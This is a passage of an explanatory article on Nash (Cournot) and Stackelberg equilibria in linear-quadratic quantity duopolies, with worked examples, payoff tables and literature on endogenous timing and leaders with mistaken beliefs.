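# Stackelberg leadership and Nash equilibrium in linear-quadratic quantity games: who earns more, and what wrong beliefs do to a leader

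## What do Nash and Stackelberg play mean in a quantity game?

A duopoly is a market with two sellers. Economics has two standard models of duopoly in which each firm chooses a quantity and the price then adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. In Cournot's model, from 1838, the firms choose at the same time. In Stackelberg's, from 1934, one firm (the leader) chooses first, and the other (the follower) sees that quantity before choosing its own. Even with the same demand, costs and aims, profits differ between the two models because the Stackelberg leader can plan for the follower's reaction.

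Game theorists call the outcome of the first model a Nash equilibrium and the outcome of the second a Stackelberg equilibrium. The difference between a firm's profits in the two equilibria is the value to that firm of committing before its rival does.

### The market

Suppose that both firms make the same good at the same constant cost per unit, and that each extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1. The margin, m, is the highest price any buyer would pay minus the unit cost. If that price is 20 and the unit cost is 8, m is 12, which is the most a firm can earn on a unit. Profits depend on the highest price and the unit cost only through m, so a highest price of 30 and a unit cost of 18 give the same game. With m = 12, a firm that makes 5 units while its rival makes 3 earns 12 − 5 − 3 = 4 per unit, or 20 in total, and the rival earns 12.

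Two brands of a good are often similar without being identical, and then a firm's price reacts more to its own output than to its rival's. To allow for this, let firm i earn

q_i(m − b·q_i − g·q_j),

where q_i is its own quantity and q_j the other firm's. The own slope b is the amount by which one more unit of a firm's own output lowers its price, and the cross slope g is the amount by which one more unit from the rival does so. Their ratio is t = g/b. Identical goods have t = 1, as in the market just described, where both slopes equal 1. Partial substitutes have t between 0 and 1, and at t = 0 each firm is a monopolist in a market of its own. The payoff is quadratic in the quantities and, as the next step will show, the rule for a firm's best quantity is a straight line. Hence the name linear-quadratic quantity game.

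In *Linear demand systems for differentiated goods*, Choné and Linnemer (2020) trace the price rule behind this payoff to work that Richard Levitan and Martin Shubik began in the early 1960s, partly to run a business game on an IBM computer. Levitan and Shubik later derived the rule from a buyer with quadratic tastes. With two goods, this buyer gets a(q_1 + q_2) − ½(b·q_1² + 2g·q_1·q_2 + b·q_2²) from them, minus what the buyer pays for them, and buys each good until one more unit is worth exactly its price. That gives a price of a − b·q_i − g·q_j for good i, and subtracting the unit cost from a leaves m. Choné and Linnemer observe that economists use linear demand when they need closed-form answers, so its linearity is better read as a convenience than as a finding about real buyers.

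### Choosing at once

Hold the rival's quantity q_j fixed and ask what firm i should do. Its payoff is (m − g·q_j)·q_i − b·q_i², which rises at first and then falls as q_i grows. One more unit adds m − g·q_j − 2b·q_i to profit, and the firm should stop where this reaches zero:

q_i = (m − g·q_j)/(2b).

This is firm i's best response (or zero, if the formula is negative). In the running example, with m = 12 and b = g = 1, it is (12 − q_j)/2, so a firm cuts its output by half a unit for every unit its rival adds. A firm playing its best response earns b·q_i², which here is the square of its output.

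In a Nash equilibrium, each firm's quantity is a best response to the other's. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes the idea as a steady state in which players who know how the others behave have no reason to behave differently. The two firms in the example are alike, so their common quantity solves q = (12 − q)/2, which gives q = 4. Total output is 8, and each firm earns 4 per unit, for a Nash payoff of 16.

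The French mathematician and economist Augustin Cournot found this solution more than a century before Nash gave his general definition. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (Cournot 2008, an English reprint of chapters from the 1838 book), he imagined two proprietors who own identical springs and supply the same market. Each controls only his own quantity and picks the one that is best for him given what the other sells, and the other may then want to change his own. Cournot followed these reactions step by step. In the running example, if firm 1 starts at 6 units, firm 2 answers with 3, firm 1 moves to 4.5, firm 2 to 3.75, firm 1 to 4.125, and so on. The distance from 4 halves at every step, and this kind of convergence is why Cournot called the equilibrium stable. The story is odd because each proprietor keeps treating the other's quantity as fixed even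 though it keeps changing. The modern definition drops the sequence of reactions and requires only that each quantity be the best response to the other.

Cournot also saw that the two firms could earn more by agreement. If each held its output to 3, each would earn 6 a unit and 18 in total, compared with 16 at the Nash equilibrium. But a firm's best response to 3 is 4.5, which would earn it 20.25 as long as the other kept to the agreement. The agreement can therefore last only "by means of a formal engagement", as Cournot put it.

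### Choosing in turn

The leader–follower model comes from a 1934 German book by Heinrich von Stackelberg, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (von Stackelberg, 2011). Its translators mention that an early reviewer, Wassily Leontief, rendered the verb *sich richten* as "to follow", but they prefer the more literal "to orientate oneself". Their wording is perhaps clearer, because a follower bases its decision on a quantity it can see.

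Today's method for solving such a game is backward induction, which means working out the last move first. Osborne illustrates it with a challenger who may enter an incumbent's market. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either give way, in which case the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1, or fight, in which case both get 0. After entry, the incumbent prefers 1 to 0, so it gives way. The challenger can foresee this, so it enters to get 2 rather than the 1 it would get by staying out.

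The quantity game works the same way, except that the leader has a continuum of possible moves. Whatever quantity q_1 the leader makes, the follower will answer with (12 − q_1)/2. The leader's profit is therefore

q_1(12 − q_1 − (12 − q_1)/2) = ½·q_1(12 − q_1).

The leader's payoff curve shows its profit as a function of its own quantity when the other firm always best responds. The curve is zero at 0 and 12 units and peaks at 6 units, where the leader earns 18. The follower then produces 3 units and earns 9. Osborne derives the same result for any margin m: the leader earns m²/8 and the follower m²/16, while each firm earns m²/9 if they choose simultaneously. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower best responds to every quantity and the leader picks the best point on the resulting curve. The leader's profit at that point is its Stackelberg payoff. In other markets, the proportional gain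 over the Nash payoff depends only on t.

The leader earns extra profit because the follower produces less when the leader produces more. If the leader raised its quantity from the Nash level of 4 to 5 and the follower stayed at 4, the leader would sell 5 units at 3 each and earn 15 instead of 16. But the follower cuts its quantity to 3.5, which raises the price to 3.5, so the leader earns 17.5.

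The leader's 6 is not a best response to the follower's 3. The best response is 4.5, as in the broken agreement above, and would earn the leader 20.25. So once the follower has produced its 3 units, the leader would like to cut back, and it earns 18 only because it can't. If it could still revise its output, the follower would have no reason to believe it would stay at 6, and the two firms would be back on Cournot's staircase, heading for 4 each. Osborne (2017), in the lecture slides *ECO316*, starts from the principle that more options are always better for a decision-maker alone, leaving aside the effort of deciding. The principle can fail with two players, since a Stackelberg leader earns more when it can't revise its output.

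Observation matters just as much, because moving first gains the leader nothing if the follower cannot see its quantity. Suppose the leader produces first and cannot undo it, but the follower must choose without seeing how much the leader made. If the follower guesses 6 and makes 3, the leader does better producing 4.5 than 6, so the guess is wrong. The leader has no reason to depart from the follower's guess only when that guess is 4.

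The follower might also try to commit, by announcing that it will make 4 units whatever the leader does. If the leader believes this, its best quantity is also 4, and neither firm then wants to change its plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium even of the sequential game. But if the leader makes 6 anyway, the follower earns 4 × 2 = 8 by carrying out its threat and 9 by cutting its output to 3. For this kind of reason, Osborne finds Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory for games with an order of moves and uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be best from every point the game could reach. Backward induction finds that equilibrium here. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in an endorsement of the English edition of von Stackelberg's book that the 1934 model anticipated the concept by many years.

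This analysis assumes that the follower cares only about its own profit, but people do not always behave that way. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, both get nothing. Backward induction predicts that the proposer keeps everything, or all but the smallest coin. Osborne describes the first experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran with 42 students in Cologne. Proposers demanded 65% of the money on average, and 69% a week later, and the other side rejected almost a fifth of the offers. A follower who accepted a profit of 8 instead of 9 to punish a greedy leader would be acting much like those students. The leader would lose much more than the follower, because producing 6 units against the follower's 4 earns it only 12.

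Von Stackelberg instead doubted that any firm would agree to follow. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, quote his 1934 book as predicting that "eventually the duopolist who initially gave in will make a new attempt" at dominance. When both firms try to lead, the book calls the market a Bowley duopoly. In the running example, each firm would then produce 6, for a total of 12, and the price would fall to cost, leaving no profit. Two retailers in Wako and Ohta's own linear model also earn zero profit, and the arrangement lasts only if the manufacturer compensates them with rebates. They note that to hold the lead, a firm has to invest aggressively and irrevocably, for instance by building up stock or a production facility. Labeling one firm the leader in the equations assumes that it has already done so.

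Here are the outcomes side by side for m = 12 and b = g = 1:

| What the firms do | Quantities | Profit per unit | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at once (Nash) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Firm 1 leads (Stackelberg) | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Keep an agreement | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| Both try to lead | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Leading raises the leader's profit by 2 and lowers the follower's by 7, so joint profit falls from 32 to 27. Total output rises from 8 to 9, which lowers the price by 1 and benefits buyers.

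### Strategic substitutes and complements

The leader in this market gains because its rival responds by producing less. The usual terms for how rivals respond to each other, in this and other games, come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper published in 1985. They depend on marginal profit, the profit a firm makes on one more unit of its own activity. If more aggressive play by one firm lowers the other's marginal profit, the other wants to do less, and the firms' actions are strategic substitutes. If it raises the other's marginal profit, the other wants to do more, and the actions are strategic complements.

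In the linear-quadratic quantity game, firm i's marginal profit is m − 2b·q_i − g·q_j, so an extra unit from the rival changes it by −g. Quantities are therefore strategic substitutes when g is positive and strategic complements when g is negative. g is negative when buyers use the two goods together and more of one makes the other worth more. With m = 12 and b = g = 1, a rival's increase from 4 to 6 units lowers a firm's best response from 4 to 3. With g = −1, the same increase raises it from 8 to 9.

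Strategic substitutes are different from substitute goods, although this game has both. When firms set prices and demand is linear, a firm whose rival in a substitute good cuts its price will want to cut its own too, so the goods are substitutes but the prices are strategic complements. Quantities can also be strategic complements. Bulow and colleagues give constant-elasticity demand, where a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage, as a case where this can happen.

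## How much does a leader gain, and when is it better to lead than to follow?

In the market with m = 12 and b = g = 1, each firm earns 16 at the Nash equilibrium, while under Stackelberg leadership the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. A leader that understands its market never earns less than its Nash payoff, whatever the slopes, but its gain shrinks very fast as the goods become less alike. When quantities are strategic complements, the follower earns more than the leader.

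### Why an informed leader never falls below its Nash payoff

Suppose the leader makes its Nash quantity, 4. The follower sees this and chooses its best response, which is also 4. Both firms are then at the Nash equilibrium, and the leader earns 16. The leader can always choose this quantity, so it can earn at least 16, and some other quantity may earn it more.

A Stackelberg leader earns at least its Nash payoff. Let R(q) be the follower's best response when the leader chooses quantity q, and let u(q, R(q)) be the leader's resulting payoff. The Stackelberg payoff is the maximum of u(q, R(q)) over all the quantities the leader could choose, including its Nash quantity. If the leader chooses its Nash quantity, the follower's best response is the follower's Nash quantity, and the leader earns its Nash payoff.

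This argument does not require linearity, and it applies equally well when players choose prices or advertising budgets instead of quantities. If a game has several Nash equilibria, the argument applies to each of them, so the leader earns at least as much as it would in the equilibrium that is most profitable for it.

This result assumes, as in von Stackelberg's model, that the follower sees the leader's quantity and that the leader cannot change it afterwards. It also assumes that the follower best responds to that quantity. If the follower answered 4 units with 5, its own profit would fall only from 16 to 15, but the leader's would fall from 16 to 12.

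The best response must also be unique. It always is in the linear-quadratic game, because a firm's profit rises to a single peak and then falls. In other games, a tie could hurt the leader. For example, when m = 12, b = 1 and g = −1, each firm makes 12 units at the Nash equilibrium and earns 144. Suppose the follower must also pay a fixed cost of 144 if it produces anything. If the leader makes 12, the follower is indifferent between making 12 and making nothing, and if it makes nothing, the leader earns zero. This leader could break the tie by producing slightly more than 12, but a leader with only a few possible actions may not have that option.

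The last assumption is that the leader knows its own payoff and the follower's response well enough to find the quantity that maximizes its true payoff. A leader with wrong beliefs maximizes a different payoff function, and its real payoff at the quantity it chooses can be lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

These assumptions guarantee only that the leader does no worse. According to the lecture slides *Oligopoly Theory*, it does strictly better if the slope of the follower's best response is not zero. At the Nash quantity, a tiny change in the leader's output has almost no direct effect on its profit, because that quantity is already the best one against the follower's, so the main effect comes through the follower's response. In the linear-quadratic game, one more unit from the leader changes the follower's output by −g/(2b), and each extra unit from the follower changes the leader's profit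 by −g times the leader's output. Multiplying these gives g²/(2b) times the leader's output, which is positive whether g is positive or negative. So the leader always wants to produce more than its Nash quantity, with strategic complements as well as substitutes.

### The leader's payoff curve

To find out how much more, put the follower's best response, (m − g·q)/(2b), into the leader's payoff. As long as the follower produces something, the leader earns

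q(m − b·q − g(m − g·q)/(2b)) = q[m(2b − g) − (2b² − g²)q]/(2b).

If g² < 2b², the term in q² is negative and the curve is a downward parabola. It is zero at q = 0 and at q = m(2b − g)/(2b² − g²), so it peaks halfway between them:

leader's quantity = m(2b − g)/(2(2b² − g²)).

Setting q = (m − g·q)/(2b) gives the Nash quantity, m/(2b + g). With m = 12 and b = g = 1, the leader's quantity is 6 and the Nash quantity is 4.

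At the peak, the leader earns m²(2b − g)²/(8b(2b² − g²)). The Nash payoff is b·m²/(2b + g)². Dividing the first by the second removes m, and what is left depends only on the ratio t = g/b:

Stackelberg payoff / Nash payoff = (4 − t²)²/(8(2 − t²)) = 1 + t⁴/(8(2 − t²)).

At t = 1 this ratio is 1.125, so a leader selling a good identical to its rival's earns 12.5% more than in the Nash equilibrium. At t = 0.5 it earns only about 0.45% more.

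The leader's 12.5% gain also holds when the firms' costs differ. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996) analyse two firms that sell the same good with different unit costs. If firm i's margin is a_i and its rival's is a_j, firm i earns (2a_i − a_j)²/8 as leader and (2a_i − a_j)²/9 at Nash, a ratio of 9/8 whether firm i is the more or less efficient firm. These formulas assume that the follower always stays in the market, which requires the smaller margin to be at least two thirds of the larger.

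The leader's payoff curve is a parabola, symmetric around its peak, so the leader earns its Nash payoff both at the Nash quantity and at the mirror image of that quantity on the other side of the peak. In the example, the Nash quantity is 4 and the peak is at 6, so the mirror image is 8. A leader that makes 8 units faces a follower that makes 2, and it earns 8 × 2 = 16, the same as at Nash. It earns more than 16 between 4 and 8, and less outside that range.

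For t between −1 and 1, the upper end of the range is 2/(2 − t²) times the Nash quantity. This is twice the Nash quantity when the goods are identical, but only about 14% above it when t = 0.5. With m = 12, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the range runs from 4.8 to about 5.49. If a leader in this market made 6 units, which would be the best choice for identical goods, it would earn 22.5, less than its Nash payoff of 23.04.

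### Why weak interaction makes leadership nearly worthless

The t⁴ in the formula comes from the follower's reaction. If the leader adds a unit, the follower cuts its output by t/2 units, and each unit it cuts raises the leader's price by g. Halving the interaction between the two goods therefore halves both the follower's response and the effect of each unit of that response on the leader's price.

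With m = 12 and b = 1, the leader's profit at the Nash quantity rises at a rate of about 2 per extra unit when t = 1 and about 0.6 when t = 0.5. The leader's best quantity is 2 units above Nash when t = 1 but only 0.34 above when t = 0.5. Because the slope falls linearly to zero at the leader's best quantity, the total gain is half the initial slope times the increase in quantity, or 2 when t = 1 and 0.10 when t = 0.5. For small t, the initial slope and the increase in quantity are each roughly proportional to t², so the gain is roughly proportional to t⁴.

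This table shows how the outcome changes with t when one firm leads. All figures are relative to Nash.

| t | Leader's quantity | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50% | +12.5% | −44% |
| 0.75 | +20% | +2.8% | −14% |
| 0.5 | +7% | +0.45% | −3.5% |
| 0.25 | +1.6% | +0.03% | −0.4% |
| −0.5 | +7% | +0.45% | +3.6% |
| −1 | +50% | +12.5% | +56% |

The leader's gain is the same for t and −t, since only even powers of t enter the formula. The follower's payoff changes by much more than the leader's in every row. When t is small, the leader's extra output is proportional to t², and each extra unit hurts or helps the follower in proportion to t, so the follower's payoff changes roughly with t³. A firm selling a loosely related substitute therefore loses far more by following than it gains by leading. At t = 0.5, for example, leading adds 0.10 to a Nash payoff of 23.04,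 while following subtracts 0.82.

### Leading against following

When the leader chooses its best quantity, the follower makes

m(4b² − 2b·g − g²)/(4b(2b² − g²))

and earns b times the square of this. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives

m²·t³(4 − 3t)/(16b(2 − t²)²).

The leader's payoff minus the follower's has the same sign as t³(4 − 3t). This is positive for t between 0 and 4/3, where leading is better, and negative for t below 0, where following is better.

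The formula stops applying before t reaches 4/3, so it does not show that following becomes better again above that value. The follower's quantity reaches zero at t = √5 − 1, or about 1.24, and beyond that point the formula gives the follower a profit from a negative output. From there up to t = 2, the leader makes m/g units, just enough to keep the follower out, and the follower earns nothing. For complements, the formulas hold down to t = −√2, where the parabola flattens out and the leader would want to expand without limit. Neither boundary matters much for the demand system that Choné and Linnemer trace to Levitan and Shubik. For its buyer to prefer a mix of the two goods in the usual way, the own slope must be at least as large as the cross slope, which keeps t between −1 and 1.

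Following is better than leading with complements, as the example with m = 12, b = 1 and g = −1 shows, again without a fixed cost. The leader makes 18 units and earns 162, while the follower makes 15 and earns 225. Both earn more than the Nash payoff of 144. To draw more output from the follower, the leader has to make more than would be best against the follower's 15 units. The follower benefits from the leader's 18 units without having to overproduce.

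van Damme and Hurkens (2001), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, give a short proof of this ranking for firms that set prices, and it works here too. The follower could have copied the leader's 18 units, in which case both would have earned 216. It chose 15 because that earns it more, 225. The leader would have liked the follower to make 18, since more output from the rival helps it, so its 162 is less than 216. And 162 is more than 144, because the leader could have had 144 by making its Nash quantity. The follower therefore earns more than the leader, and the leader more than at Nash.

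### Setting prices instead of quantities

The same formulas describe many markets in which firms choose prices. Take the differentiated goods with m = 12, b = 1 and g = 0.5, and let x_i be firm i's price minus its unit cost. Solving the two price equations for the quantities shows that firm i sells (6 − x_i + 0.5·x_j)/0.75 units and earns

x_i(6 − x_i + 0.5·x_j)/0.75.

Apart from the division by 0.75, this is the payoff of a linear-quadratic game with a margin of 6, an own slope of 1 and a cross slope of −0.5. The goods are still substitutes, but the prices are strategic complements, so now it is better to follow. The payoffs in the two cases are:

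| What the firms set | Nash | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 23.04 | 23.14 | 22.22 |
| Prices | 21.33 | 21.43 | 22.10 |

The price leader raises its price above the Nash level. The follower raises its own price by less, so it undercuts the leader and sells more. In van Damme and Hurkens's model, the range of prices at which a leader earns at least its Nash profit starts at the Nash price, just as the range of quantities starts at the Nash quantity.

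Every payoff in the first row of the table is higher than the one below it. Boyer and Moreaux (1987), in *On Stackelberg Equilibria with Differentiated Products*, found that leaders, followers and firms that choose at once all earn more when firms set quantities if the goods are substitutes, as in the table, and more when firms set prices if the goods are complements. Buyers are always best off with price competition. The paper also ranks the markets by total surplus, the combined gain of buyers and firms. For both substitutes and complements, the order from highest to lowest is simultaneous price setting, price leadership, markets where one firm sets a price and the other a quantity, quantity leadership, and simultaneous quantity setting. Leadership therefore raises total surplus when firms set quantities and lowers it when they set prices. For a firm that sells substitutes, what the firms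 set can matter much more than who moves first. In the table, a leader earns 1.71 more with quantities than with prices, while leading instead of moving at once adds only about 0.10 in either case.

### Beyond straight lines

Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that when two identical players move in turn, the first mover earns more than the second if the follower's best response slopes downward, and less if it slopes upward (as recounted in Chuman, 2010, *Comparing Cournot and Stackelberg Duopoly*).

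Dowrick (1986), in *von Stackelberg and Cournot Duopoly*, asked whether two firms could agree on who should lead. If both best responses slope downward, they can't, whether or not their profit functions are similar, because each wants to lead. If both slope upward and the profit functions are similar, they can't agree either, because each wants the other to lead. Van Damme and Hurkens make the same point about firms that set prices. Identical firms both prefer to follow, and they still do if the differences between them are not too large.

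A leader may produce less than its Nash quantity even when its rival's best response slopes upward. Chuman reports a 1999 result by Okuguchi for firms that sell the same good, with demand curved so that each firm raises its output when the other does. The follower earns the most and the simultaneous movers the least, as in the linear game with g = −1, but here the leader makes less than its Nash quantity. Because the goods are substitutes, the leader wants its rival to produce less, so it cuts its own output. In the linear game, a leader whose rival responds to more output with more also benefits from the rival's output, so it expands.

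von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, found that the follower's payoff can never lie between the other two. It is either higher than the leader's payoff or lower than the Nash payoff. His result requires a symmetric game with a single symmetric Nash equilibrium. It also requires that a player who always best responds gains steadily, or loses steadily, as the opponent's action increases. The linear-quadratic game meets these conditions for t between −1 and 1, except at t = 0, where nothing the other firm does matters. At t = 1 the follower's 9 is below the Nash payoff of 16, and at t = −1 its 225 is above the leader's 162. So there is no symmetric game of this kind in which following is a tolerable second best, better than moving at once but worse than leading. In a 2003 version of the paper, von Stengel suggested that this makes it hard for players to settle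 the order of moves themselves, since either both want to go first or both want to go second.

### When firms choose their own timing

Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky turned the order of moves into a choice in 1990. In one of their games, each firm first announces whether it will produce early or late, and it must keep to its announcement. The firms then learn each other's timing and choose their quantities. If both picked the same period, they choose at once and play the Nash equilibrium. If they picked different periods, the early firm leads and the late one follows. With m = 12 and b = g = 1, the choice of period comes down to this table, in which firm 1's payoff comes first:

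| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 early | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| Firm 1 late | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Firm 1 earns more by producing early, whether firm 2 produces late (18 rather than 16) or early (16 rather than 9). The same is true for firm 2, so both firms produce early, neither leads, and each earns its Nash payoff. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, set out the same game with a margin of 24. Doubling the margin quadruples every payoff, to 64 at Nash, 72 for a leader and 36 for a follower, but doesn't change when the firms choose to produce.

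When two similar firms are equally free to move early, neither earns the extra profit from leading. The Stackelberg payoff is still the most either firm could earn by committing, but a firm needs some timing advantage to get it, such as having entered the market first. In *Stackelberg versus Cournot Equilibrium*, Amir and Grilo (1999) looked for the weakest conditions on demand and costs that lead to each order of moves in quantity games. They confirmed that simultaneous play predominates, but also found restrictive conditions under which sequential play is the natural outcome.

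The timing game has a different outcome with strategic complements. At g = −1, each firm earns 144 if both move in the same period. Otherwise, the leader earns 162 and the follower earns 225. Each firm therefore prefers to move in a different period from its rival, and the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one with each firm as leader. Both firms earn more in either equilibrium than in simultaneous play, but each would rather be the follower.

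Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, showed with a counterexample that the slopes of the best responses are not enough to predict the order of moves. The prediction also requires that each player's payoff move in only one direction as the other player's action increases. The linear-quadratic game meets this condition, because more output from the rival always lowers a player's payoff when g is positive and always raises it when g is negative.

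In other games, one of these two properties can hold without the other. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, work through the combinations. They mention private contributions to a public good, where each player benefits when the other contributes more but responds by contributing less. Both players then want to lead, as in the standard quantity game, and both move early. The leader gains by contributing less and leaving more of the cost to the follower.

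The firms can agree on who leads if their best responses slope in opposite directions. In Toshimitsu's *On endogenous Stackelberg leadership*, this happens when one firm's product becomes more valuable as its rival sells more, but not the other way round. Suppose that m = 12 and b = 1 for both firms, but the cross slope is −1 for firm 1 and 1 for firm 2. At the Nash equilibrium, firm 1 makes 7.2 units and firm 2 makes 2.4, and they earn 51.84 and 5.76. If firm 1 leads, it cuts its output to 6 units so that firm 2, whose sales benefit it, will make more. Firm 2 then makes 3 units, and the payoffs rise to 54 and 9. If firm 2 leads, it makes 2 units, and the payoffs are 49 for firm 1 and 6 for firm 2. Firm 1 therefore prefers to move first whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2's best response is to move second, so both earn more than at Nash.

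The prediction that firms choose quantities simultaneously also depends on their announcing their timing before they choose how much to make. Hamilton and Slutsky also study a game without this step. Each firm either commits to a quantity in the first period, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or waits to see what its rival did. If both wait, they play the Nash equilibrium in the second period. Van Damme and Hurkens analyse this game for quantities and find three equilibria without randomisation: both firms commit to their Nash quantities, or either one commits to its leader quantity while the other waits. But a firm that plans to commit to its Nash quantity would do just as well by waiting if its rival commits to the Nash quantity or also waits, and better if its rival commits to any other quantity. Ruling out such plans leaves only the two Stackelberg outcomes.

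Neither firm knows which of the two to expect, and if both commit to their leader quantities in the example, both earn zero. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that a difference in costs can determine which firm leads, because commitment is riskier for the less efficient firm. Suppose the margins are 12 and 9. By committing to its leader quantity against a rival that waits, the efficient firm raises its payoff from 25 to 28.1, while the inefficient firm would raise its own only from 4 to 4.5. If both commit, the efficient firm still earns 11.25 and the inefficient one loses 4.5. The efficient firm therefore leads. Van Damme and Hurkens reach this conclusion using risk dominance, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion for choosing between equilibria by how risky each is when players are unsure what to expect. They find that the efficient firm also leads when firms set prices, even though the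 leader then has the worse role. The inefficient firm gains more from waiting and so holds out longer.

All these games let a firm produce only once. Romano and Yildirim, in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, study players who can later add to their first choice but not reduce it. Depending on the game, the result may be the Nash outcome, one or both Stackelberg outcomes, or a range that includes the Nash outcome and at least one Stackelberg outcome. With m = 12 and b = g = 1, leadership can survive because, once the follower has produced, the leader would like to cut back from 6 units to 4.5, so being allowed to produce more doesn't help it. In the example with cross slopes of −1 and 1, firm 1 would benefit from being allowed to produce more. It leads by holding its output down to 6, and once firm 2 has made its 3 units, firm 1 would like to expand to 7.5.

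## How can a leader with wrong beliefs earn less than at Nash?

A leader is sure of at least its Nash payoff only if it knows its own payoff and how the follower will respond. Suppose that firm 1 still moves first and still cannot revise its output, but believes something false. In the market with m = 12 and b = g = 1, a leader that makes q units against a best-responding follower earns

18 − ½(q − 6)²,

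which is above the Nash payoff of 16 only if q lies between 4 and 8. A false belief costs the leader nothing by itself. It does harm if it moves the leader's quantity away from 6, or if the follower answers that quantity differently from the way the leader expected.

### Misjudging demand

Suppose the leader believes that the margin is m̂, while the follower knows that it is 12. The leader makes m̂/2 units, which would be optimal if the margin were m̂, and the follower best responds to that quantity using the true margin. The leader then earns 18 − (m̂ − 12)²/8, which is less than its Nash profit of 16 if m̂ is below 8 or above 16.

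| Margin the leader believes in | Its quantity | Payoff it expects | Payoff it gets | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 12 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| 14 | 7 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 16 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 1 |

A leader that believes the margin is 8 earns 16, twice the payoff it expected, but it gains nothing from leading because it would also have earned 16 at the Nash equilibrium.

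The leader's loss grows with the square of its error in quantity. An error of one unit lowers profit by 0.5, two units by 2, three by 4.5 and four by 8. Small errors lose little because the profit curve is flat near its peak. The gain from leading is fixed at 2, so an error of four units loses four times that amount.

The more similar the goods are, the larger the mistake a leader can make and still earn more than at Nash. If it knows both slopes, its error about the margin must be smaller than a fraction t²/(4 − t²) of the true margin. This fraction is a third for identical goods but only a fifteenth at t = 0.5, where the leader has to estimate the margin at between 11.2 and 12.8. Missing this range by a little reduces the leader's payoff only slightly, since the whole gain from leading in that market is about 0.10.

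Mistakes about the slopes vary more in their effects. Suppose the leader knows that the goods are identical and that m is 12, but thinks that each unit lowers the price by s instead of 1. It makes 6/s units, and it earns less than its Nash payoff of 16 if s is under 0.75 or over 1.5. A mistake about the cross slope alone does almost no harm here. If the leader has m and b right and believes that g is anywhere from 0 to 1, it makes between 5.1 and 6 units and earns at least 17.6. A leader that thinks g is 0 believes that its rival doesn't affect it, so it makes the monopoly quantity, 6. With linear demand and identical goods, that is also the Stackelberg leader's quantity, so it earns the full 18. The two quantities are equal here because t = 1. When g is really 0.5, 6 units is too many, and a leader with the same belief earns less than at Nash.

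### When both firms think they lead

A firm can know demand perfectly and still be wrong about its role. If both firms believe they lead, each makes 6 units and earns nothing. Economists call this outcome the Bowley duopoly or Stackelberg disequilibrium.

The second name fits von Stackelberg's own view better than the modern term "Stackelberg equilibrium". In *Landmark History of Economic Thought*, a chapter in the English edition of his 1934 book, von Stackelberg (2011) treated duopoly as central to the problem of unstable market structures. His German word for them, *gleichgewichtslose*, means "without equilibrium". Textbooks later explained this instability by how much each firm understands. In Marwha's lecture notes, a firm is sophisticated if it knows its rival's best responses and naive if it doesn't. A sophisticated firm facing a naive one becomes the leader, and the market settles.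 If both firms are sophisticated, both try to lead, which can start a price war that lasts until one agrees to follow.

A firm that is unsure of its role can hedge. Suppose it thinks that its rival will best respond to its quantity with probability p, and will otherwise make 6 units whatever the firm does. The firm's best quantity is then 3/(1 − p/2), which rises from 3 when the rival is certain to lead to 6 when the rival is certain to follow. At p = 1/2 the best quantity is 4, the same as at Nash, but the expected payoff is 12, compared with 16 at Nash. The firm can expect to earn at least 16 only if p is at least 7/8.

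The collapse to zero happens only with identical goods. At t = 0.5, two firms that both make the leader's quantity earn 22.04 each, about 1 less than at Nash. If they set prices instead and both choose the leader's price, they also earn 22.04 each, but this is more than the 21.33 they would earn at the Nash equilibrium in prices. The two outcomes are identical, with each firm selling about 5.14 units at 4.29 above cost. The comparison with Nash differs because price leaders err towards high prices and quantity leaders towards high output. With complementary goods (g = −1), two would-be quantity leaders make 18 units each and earn 216, far above both the Nash payoff of 144 and the 162 that a leader earns when its rival follows. So this mistake hurts both firms when their actions are strategic substitutes and helps both when their actions are strategic complements.

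### When the follower does not see the leader's quantity

Suppose next that the leader makes 6 units, but the other firm doesn't see this and makes its Nash quantity of 4. The leader earns 12 instead of the 18 it expected. If the other firm might see the leader's quantity, and makes 4 when it doesn't, a leader making 6 units earns at least its Nash profit of 16 on average only if the chance of being seen is at least two in three.

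Few firms see a rival's output exactly, and few see nothing at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens in between, and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, set out the argument with a game in which each firm has two possible quantities. The running example gives a game of the same kind if the leader can make 6 or 4 and the follower 3 or 4. The leader's payoff comes first:

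| | Follower makes 3 | Follower makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| Leader makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

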